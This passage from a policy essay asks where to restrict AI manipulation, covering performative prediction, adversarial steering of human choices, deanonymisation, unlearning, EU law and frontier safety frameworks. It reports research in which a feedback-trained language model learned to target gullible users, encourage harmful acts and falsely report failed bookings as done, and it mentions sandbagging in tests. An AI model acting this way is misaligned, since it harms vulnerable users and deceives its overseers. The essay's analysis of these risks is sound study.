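*Z* is a case, such as a borrower and whether she defaults, and ℓ is the penalty for error. The settings *θ* appear twice, so a developer can reduce the risk either by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict.

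Perdomo and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. After a forecast of 60 the true chance is 62, and after a forecast of 62 it is 62.4. If the forecaster keeps correcting the forecast, it settles at 62.5, where forecast and chance agree. They call such a point *performatively stable*. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 66.7 per cent, which makes the true chance 63.3. The forecaster scores better by exaggerating, because this pushes the coin towards a more predictable result.

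This calculation does not describe what anyone wants. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that performative prediction relies on assumptions about how smoothly people's data respond to a model, whereas other approaches model people's aims. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the population and the penalty for error is well behaved. They also assume that the same model always produces the same distribution. Lucas would presumably object to that assumption, since people who have dealt with a model before may respond differently the next time.

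### How far a platform can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this influence into a quantity that a regulator could measure. For a population *U* and a set 𝓕 of actions available to a platform, its performative power is

P = sup_{*f* ∈ 𝓕} (1/|*U*|) Σ_{*u* ∈ *U*} E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))]

Here *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is what she would do if the platform took action *f*. The formula averages the size of the change over everyone and takes the largest average that any available action could produce. If the most a video site could do by changing its recommendations is shift viewers' time on political videos by an average of five minutes a day, its power over that behaviour is five minutes a day.

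Hardt and colleagues show that a platform with little performative power can't do much better than learn from the data it already has. A platform with a lot of this power can gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable, and it can learn how through randomised tests. The researchers based a lower limit for this power on an earlier study of search advertisements, in which an advertisement's position changed the number of clicks by 0.0048 per display, or about 21 per cent. This amounts to 48,000 clicks over 10 million displays, and the search company can produce this effect without a theory of why people click on whatever is at the top.

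One theoretical result supports the proposed boundary. In a model of a monopoly whose users respond rationally, the firm has the most power when it can set a different rule for each person. A single rule mainly moves people who are close to meeting it, while individual rules can push each person as far as they are willing to go. But this assumes that the firm knows everyone's limit, and real persuaders gained little from the personal details they had. Competition may matter more than individual rules, because in a similar model with two equivalent firms competing for the same users, each firm's power falls to zero.

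### Forecasts that cause their own success

The coin has only one stable forecast, but some situations have several. Suppose a weak bank has a 30 per cent chance of failing if a respected forecaster publishes a forecast of 30 per cent. If she publishes 95 per cent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure becomes 95 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate, but her expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. A forecaster who cares only about her score will therefore publish 95 per cent and start a bank run. She can do this by knowing how depositors as a group respond to bad news, without knowing anything about any individual depositor.

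The usual defence against dishonest forecasting is a *proper scoring rule*, such as the Brier score. It gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

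Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, without that assumption, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not honest. For yes-or-no questions where the forecaster has limited influence on the outcome, they showed that scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one the forecaster would still believe after publishing it. They proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) modelled yes-or-no questions with audits and constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate outcomes in that model.

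Honesty alone would not protect the bank, because the forecaster would believe whichever figure she had published. Another approach is to score her only on forecasts that can't affect the outcome. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a version of this for AI in 2017. The operators choose some questions at random, keep those answers sealed until the outcome is known, and reward the system only for the sealed answers. It then gains nothing from influencing people who read the others. Training a forecaster only on questions about the past gives similar protection, because its answers can't change what has already happened.

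*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a public forecasting system, recommends wording forecasts conditionally, such as "if no action is taken", and presenting several scenarios side by side. This makes a forecast sound less inevitable, but it doesn't change how the forecaster is rewarded. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a test for the problem. Researchers tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then ask again, but say that they will ignore the answer. If the predicted experiments are simpler in the first case, the model may be selecting futures that are easy to forecast.

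People sometimes make forecasts in order to influence what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient is at risk of a disease in order to prevent it. A ban on all forecasts that change behaviour would prohibit most public health warnings.

### Steering one person with a model of many

The methods described so far treat everyone alike, or nearly so. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a model of many people to steer one person at a time. They trained a small neural network on records of people playing a simple game, until it could predict a player's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, because training it on real people would have taken far too long. Finally, they used the adversary on new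 players.

In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and sometimes won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay, and it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side. The researchers trained the network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, whose choices matched the side it was promoting in 70 per cent of trials. The adversary assigned rewards to that side when the player was likely to choose it, and to the other side when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

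The second game tested attention. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind, which made up 90 per cent, but not for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how the current player was responding, so it relied entirely on a population model. The effect was small. The 139 people who played against the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

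In the third game, players could invest up to 20 units in each of ten rounds. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version, designed to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first to win trust and then sharply cut its repayments. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another version, designed to equalise earnings, reduced the gap between the two sides. The method can therefore work for or against a player's interests.

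The network had at most ten internal units and no explicit representation of beliefs or goals, so it was a behavioural model. In the first and third games, the adversary also tracked the player's choices, which made it an individual model that lasted only as long as the game. Like Cicero, it needed no stored file on the player.

The method needed data on the right population. An adversary trained to steer a simple learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target side 73 per cent of the time, but in simulations it got the network trained on human data to do so only 58 per cent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that an adversary may push players into situations that the original data didn't cover, where the network predicts poorly. This resembles Lucas's objection, and it may be one reason the adversary did worse against real people (70 per cent) than against the network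 (76 per cent). More recently, *Position* (2025) argued that tests of AI-assisted decision-making should account for human weaknesses like these, and presented an attack that exploits the timing of people's actions.

### Finding the susceptible minority

Dezfouli and colleagues set out to build a system that steers people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a developer could produce one by accident. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, to get better ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model again, using the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

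In some conversations, which resembled therapy, simulated users described problems such as gambling, smoking or violence, and *gameable* users gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the behaviour. In one example, the trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicine from work and selling it was a clever plan. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them in this way while still giving the others appropriate advice.

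The researchers never told the model to look for vulnerable people, but training rewarded it for telling the two groups apart because treating them differently earns the highest average rating. Telling them apart requires the same calculation the card player made about a bluff. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a clue that is 90 times as common among them as among other users raises the probability that a user is gameable to about 65 per cent.

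In the main experiment, the clues were easy to find because the model saw a short profile that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other versions, in which half of the users were gameable. In one, the profiles differed only in that gameable users preferred red and the others preferred blue. The model learned to target the users who preferred red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another, the starting information about every user was identical, so the model could learn about them only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

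The favourite-colour result is a particular problem for a boundary based on modelling minds. A system that has learned that people who prefer red are easier to influence can use that correlation to choose its victims, even though the preference doesn't explain why they are easy to influence. Deleting every profile would not have prevented the targeting that the model learned through conversation.

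Two attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Mixing in standard safety examples did little, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a separate set of conversations about bookings, the model originally learned to lie that a failed booking had gone through, but with the filter it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

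Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the change. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. As in the persuasion experiments, an average over all users can hide a large effect on a few.

The researchers simulated all the users in these experiments and designed some to be easy to exploit. The results therefore show what training on feedback can produce, but not how often it happens with real people. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these are small by current standards. A milder version of the problem has occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

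## Where a restriction could be applied

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o only after people had started using it. A restriction could take effect before release, by limiting the personal data a system receives, the detail in the statistics it learns from, what it learns in training, or how strongly it influences people in tests. The EU already restricts some uses of personal data in ways that resemble the proposed boundary, although legislators wrote many of these rules to protect privacy and prevent discrimination.

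### Profiles and statistics in EU data law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, treats predictions about a person differently from statistics about a population. It defines *profiling* as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting her health, interests, reliability or movements. The definition covers both individual cells of the four-cell table, because it does not distinguish between a model of what she does and a model of what she thinks.

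Statisticians have more freedom because Article 89 of the GDPR lets countries exempt them from some of the rights that people have over their data. The UK Statistics Authority's *UKSA Guidance on the Safeguards of Statistical Processing* (2018) notes that Britain did this in its Data Protection Act 2018. In return, according to activeMind.legal's *Recital 162*, an annotated copy of one of the GDPR's explanatory notes, statistical results must be aggregate data, and nobody may use them, or the personal data behind them, to support a decision about a particular person.

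The law therefore needs a point at which information about a group counts as information about a person. PANELFIT, an EU-funded guide, explains that a person is identified when someone can distinguish her from every other member of a group, and identifiable when someone could do so by means they are reasonably likely to use. Among the card site's 10,000 players, a player is identified at about the thirteenth fact, when no other player fits. A player in a class of 39 could already be identifiable if the remaining facts were easy to find.

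The GDPR allows companies to profile people with their consent or on several other grounds. People can refuse profiling for direct marketing, and Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. So the credit score, which the behaviorist genie's designers could probably have permitted, is subject to some of the GDPR's strictest rules.

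A campaign that tests messages on random recipients and sends the best one to everybody has not profiled anyone, so the rules on profiling don't apply, though it still needs a lawful reason to hold their addresses. The definition of profiling does seem to cover a chatbot that infers a user's fears from her messages. But that inference may never be recorded, so an inspector would have trouble finding it.

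### Three bans in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and three of the bans bear on the boundary. All three have applied since February 2025. (In 2026 the EU added two more bans, both on sexual imagery.)

The first concerns predictions of crime. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that it applies only if someone sells or uses an AI system for this purpose, the system assesses the risk that a person will commit an offence, and the assessment relies solely on profiling that person or on their personality traits. This again covers both individual cells, but only for crime prediction. The European Commission's guidelines treat it as a ban on individual risk assessment, so a forecast of how many burglaries a district will record generally falls outside it.

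The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. If police combine a profile with other evidence, such as a witness's statement, the system is usually classed as high-risk instead of banned, so its makers have to meet safety and documentation requirements. Courts will have to decide how much other evidence is enough. A district forecast can affect individuals without predicting anything about them, because police who patrol a street more often will stop more of the people who live there.

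The other two bans are about influence. One, reproduced in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies only if the technique impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The other covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it has a similar harm requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the aim as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. This is close to the second definition of manipulation, influence that bypasses a person's judgement.

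Neither ban requires a profile, and both protect groups as well as individuals, so they apply to all four cells. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives examples including chatbots that promote self-harm and systems that impersonate someone. The impersonation example would cover a message forged to look as if it came from an official's old colleague, if it did enough harm.

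Because the ban requires significant harm, it leaves out a lot of influence. A campaign that misleads 2 per cent of 10 million voters may not have significantly harmed any of them, and none of them could show that they would otherwise have voted differently. But since the ban protects groups, a regulator could perhaps use a randomised test as evidence. The list of vulnerabilities is also short. The chatbot that learned to target simulated users who preferred red was exploiting a preference that correlated with gullibility. Gullibility isn't on the list, so a regulator would probably have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

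### Political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising comes closest to a rule against personalised persuasion. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025 and requires political advertisements to carry labels that show, among other things, who paid for the advertisement.

*Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, a guide by the Slovak election-monitoring group MEMO 98, lists the conditions for using personal data to target online political advertisements. The advertiser must have collected the data directly from the person, with explicit consent for this purpose alone. It can't use data on children or on anyone at least a year below voting age, and it can't use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, to profile people. According to the European Union's official text, advertisers often use observed or inferred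 data. The requirement to collect data directly from the person rules out much of this practice.

These conditions apply to small groups as well as individuals, so they cover more than a boundary at one person would. They don't apply to a message that everyone receives. For example, a party could still use a language model to write 22 messages, test them on random samples of voters without using their personal data, and show the one that performed best to the whole country.

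The regulation restricts the use of personal details, which added much less to persuasion in the British experiments than an instruction to use facts and evidence did. In response to the regulation, Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU before the rules took full effect, a result its supporters may not have wanted. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Parties lost a cheap way to reach voters, whether or not they had planned to target anyone.

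### Adding noise to statistics

A regulator could leave profiling alone and limit what published statistics reveal about each person. The standard method is *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006. Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into a published result. *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

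P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

With *ε* = 0.1, e^*ε* is about 1.11, so one person's record can make any result at most 11 per cent more likely. Suppose a snooper thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain woman's record is in the data. By Bayes' rule, the published result can raise this to at most 52.5 per cent.

For a count, the publisher can meet this standard by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/*ε*.

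| *ε* | Largest factor (e^*ε*) | Typical noise in a count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 14 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.14 |

If 1,500 out of 10,000 people moved house, noise of 14 hardly matters to a forecaster, because such totals vary by about 36 by chance alone. But the same noise easily hides whether one woman moved. This protection weakens as the publisher releases more statistics. A hundred statistics with *ε* = 0.1 each can add up to *ε* = 10, which gives almost no protection in the worst case.

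In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), Dwork and Aaron Roth give the example of a medical study which shows that smoking causes cancer, leading an insurer to raise the premium of a man it knows to be a smoker. He pays more and the insurer has learned about his health, but Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of his privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from his record, but not what they can infer about him from a finding about smokers, and a method that prevented that inference would make the study useless.

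Differential privacy therefore leaves the two population cells unrestricted and makes it harder to build either kind of individual model from a person's own record. Anyone who learns one fact about a person from another source can still apply the population's statistics to that person. The card player did this when he used other players' bluffing rate to interpret one woman's bet.

Developers can train language models under the same guarantee by capping how much each piece of text can change the model and adding noise to every change. In 2025 Google released one such model, VaultGemma, with a billion parameters. Its guarantee keeps *ε* to at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), with a tiny chance of failure. Google said it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee covers each sequence, not each person, so someone whose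 writing fills hundreds of sequences gets much less protection.

### Working out who someone is

A model that has memorised nothing about a person can still infer facts about her from what she writes to it. To test this, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users in *Beyond Memorization* and asked them to infer eight attributes, including each user's location, age, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and one of its top three was right about 95 per cent of the time. Human annotators who had studied the same profiles supplied the correct answers, so these figures partly measure agreement with the annotators.

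In one example, a user complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. Drivers make this unusual turn at many junctions in Melbourne, so GPT-4 guessed that the user lives there. It needed only this remark and general knowledge of how cities differ. Running the text through a commercial anonymiser made the models' guesses less accurate but did not prevent them, because such tools remove names and addresses but leave remarks about traffic.

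Later systems can use a person's attributes to find their name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues had language models extract clues from pseudonymous writing, search for people who matched, and check the best candidates. In their most successful test, 90 per cent of the system's claimed matches were correct, and it found 68 per cent of the true matches, compared with almost none for the best method without a language model.

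Deleting every stored profile doesn't prevent a system from inferring its users' ages and politics. Such facts barely improved persuasion or predictions of survey answers, though, so this may matter less than it seems. The reasons people give a chatbot for their beliefs are probably more useful to a manipulator, and a rule about stored data doesn't cover those either.

### Removing knowledge from a model

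Developers could filter a model's training data to try to prevent the model from learning about people. The best evidence on filtering comes from another subject. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models did as well as before on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject. But they could still use dangerous information when someone included it in a prompt.

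That exception would be a serious problem for the boundary. A filter could remove everything about named officials, which would cover part of both individual cells. But the lobbyist could then paste the official's speeches and voting record into his prompt, so the filter would mostly harm forecasters who ask about a leader without supplying such material.

Filtering training data to stop a language model from learning to model mental states would mean removing far more text than filtering out biological weapons, which are the subject of a small and fairly distinct part of what people write. Novels, news reports, emails and court judgments all describe what people want and believe. Even text that never mentions a mind can give a model some of the implicit knowledge of people that Kumar and Garrabrant described. No one has shown that a language model trained on the remaining text could still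 forecast elections.

*Unlearning* methods try to remove knowledge after training, but they have often hidden it instead. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied several methods to make models forget sets of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The retraining could not have taught the models the facts in the test, but it restored 88 per cent of the models' original accuracy on them. A chatbot with unlearned facts might be safe enough behind a company's website, but if the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can retrain it.

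### Is theory of mind in a separate place?

If a model's ability to reason about minds depended on a separate set of parameters, a developer could disable that ability and keep the others. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for such a set in *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. They identified the parameters that most affected performance on false-belief tasks, then altered them. Changing as few as 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters, or 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, clearly reduced its performance.

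Besides doing worse on theory of mind, the altered models became worse at locating information in a text and understanding language. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to how many models keep track of word order. The sensitive parameters affected this process and, through it, which earlier words the model attended to. A model that loses track of word order in a story will make mistakes about the characters' beliefs and about other things. The experiment shows that theory of mind depends on a very small set of parameters, but other abilities depend on them too.

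*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, describes the process in more detail for a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The model read short stories about two characters who fill containers with drinks and may or may not see what the other does. It gave each character, container and drink an internal label for its order in the story, and linked the labels that belonged together. When asked what a character believed, it used the labels to look back for the right drink. If one character could see the other, another label let the model retrieve what that character had observed.

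Most of this sounds like ordinary tracking of who has what, which a model also needs to summarise a contract or follow a football match. The label for who can see whom is more specific to minds and might be a better target. But the stories were very simple, and nobody has shown that removing the label would make a model less manipulative. Judging by the small model that Xie and colleagues trained, a developer might remove a model's ability to track beliefs accurately without removing its ability to exploit people.

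### Reading and changing a model's picture of its user

A less drastic option is to leave the ability in place and control what the model assumes about the person it is talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a tool for this, which they describe in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. It worked in four steps:

1. They had language models generate conversations with users of a known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.
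2. They recorded the internal activity of a chatbot, Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters, as it processed each conversation.
3. They trained simple linear classifiers, called *probes*, to recover each attribute from that activity.
4. During a new conversation, they displayed the probes' estimates to the user, and let her change them by shifting the activity in the matching direction.

Changing the estimates changed the chatbot's answers, so the chatbot was using something like these attributes and not just storing them. Nineteen people tried the dashboard. They generally liked seeing the chatbot's estimates about them, though some found it unsettling.

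A developer could use the same method to keep every estimate at "unknown". This would target the individual estimates while leaving the model's general knowledge of people intact, which is closer to the proposed boundary than filtering or unlearning can get. It would also work on attributes that the model inferred from a user's remarks, which data rules miss.

But the developer has to know which attributes to look for. Probes for age, gender, education and status would not have revealed that a chatbot was treating users who preferred red as easy to exploit. The chatbot can also still read the conversation, so it could respond to a user's fear without representing it in the direction the probe measures. And an estimate that a user is grieving can help a chatbot be kind to her or take advantage of her. Garrabrant's worry about telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones applies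 here too, though researchers can at least test it in this form.

### Thresholds for harmful manipulation

AI developers have mostly tried to restrict the effects of models rather than kinds of model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of *critical capability levels*, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025). A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for harmful manipulation, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

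Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes situations, over the course of their interactions with it. The expected result must be severe harm beyond what would be expected in a world without generative AI. If a model reaches the threshold, the company can release it only after an internal body has reviewed a *safety case*, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The body may consider, among other factors, whether competitors' models can already do the same.

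This threshold covers all four cells because it applies whether a model changes minds with a personal file, a theory of psychology or 37 factual claims. Read literally, it may miss a campaign that sends out messages written by the model, because the recipients never interact with the model. It also gives no figure for "substantially". Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, arguing that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

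Google DeepMind (2026) measures a model's *efficacy* (how much it changes people's attitudes and behaviour) and its *propensity* (how readily it uses manipulative tactics). Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to material without AI, a chatbot explicitly instructed to manipulate, or a chatbot without those instructions. Afterwards they measure participants' attitudes again, give them a chance to act on those attitudes, and explain the study. Measuring propensity matters because a doctor's honest explanation and a swindler's pitch would score the same on efficacy if they changed the same number of minds.

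In an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers this version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on the company's own judgement with little external accountability. This reliance matters more for manipulation than it would for a numerical threshold.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk in each category was "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and o1 as medium for persuasion.

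OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the category. To be tracked under the new version, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm;
- tests can measure the relevant ability;
- the harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- nobody could do it with the tools of about 2021;
- the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

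OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and that many of its problems need solutions from society as a whole, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. Persuasion most plausibly fails the third, because it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a chatbot's arguments, and the fifth, because the effect of those arguments can fade, as it did in the experiments with debaters and canvassers. The point about fading is weaker for elections, because a voter who changes her mind after the election can't change her vote.

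OpenAI said it would restrict persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The lobbyist would break these rules whether or not he had a file on the official. But OpenAI can enforce them only if it notices what he is doing, and his request to predict a vote would look much the same as a journalist's.

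Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or folding it into its existing rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed out that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", the framework's term for a risk that OpenAI studies because it might qualify later. He also thought it was a mistake to defend only against dangers that someone can already describe in detail.

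Regulation has since brought the subject back. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers always to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. OpenAI accordingly included it in its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, giving influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. The document has three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

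That position could change again. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, though the reasons it gave concerned cybersecurity. On 29 October it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully meet the revised spec.

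### Restricting the model or the effect

The best argument for restricting effects is that nobody has to know in advance how the manipulation works. Researchers expected personal details to matter more than they did, and few would have predicted that a chatbot would target users for manipulation based on their favourite colour. A good enough test would detect either method. Restricting effects would also let developers keep harmless models of individuals, such as a forecaster's model of a dictator or a tutor's model of what a pupil has misunderstood.

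Making the test sensitive enough is difficult. Suppose a model moves 2 per cent of people by 20 points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on the rest, so the average effect is 0.4 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 61,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that average effect. The whole British study had 76,977 people. Researchers could use fewer if they knew which people were susceptible, but finding out would require the sort of individual model that the boundary would restrict.

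Testing is also limited by time, because a company can't run a two-year friendship between a chatbot and a lonely person before each release. Monitoring after release can cover such a friendship, but by then the harm may have happened, and someone has to read private conversations to find it. A model might also behave better in tests than in use, a possibility that OpenAI calls *sandbagging* and lists among its research categories.

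Restricting a kind of model avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on measuring harm. An inspector can check whether an assistant has access to a user's email or keeps notes between conversations before anyone is harmed. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about mistakes applies here too, because withholding information limits what a faulty system can do even if no test revealed the fault.

The case for restricting the model is strongest where the harm depends on the withheld information, as with the forged message from an official's old colleague. Testing average persuasion on thousands of strangers would be little help in assessing that forgery. Withholding profiles would do little against a campaign that persuades strangers by making many claims quickly. Limiting the chatbot to the length and speed of a human debater cut its effect by about four points, nearly ten times what personal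 details had added in the British study, and nobody had to decide what kind of model the chatbot had.
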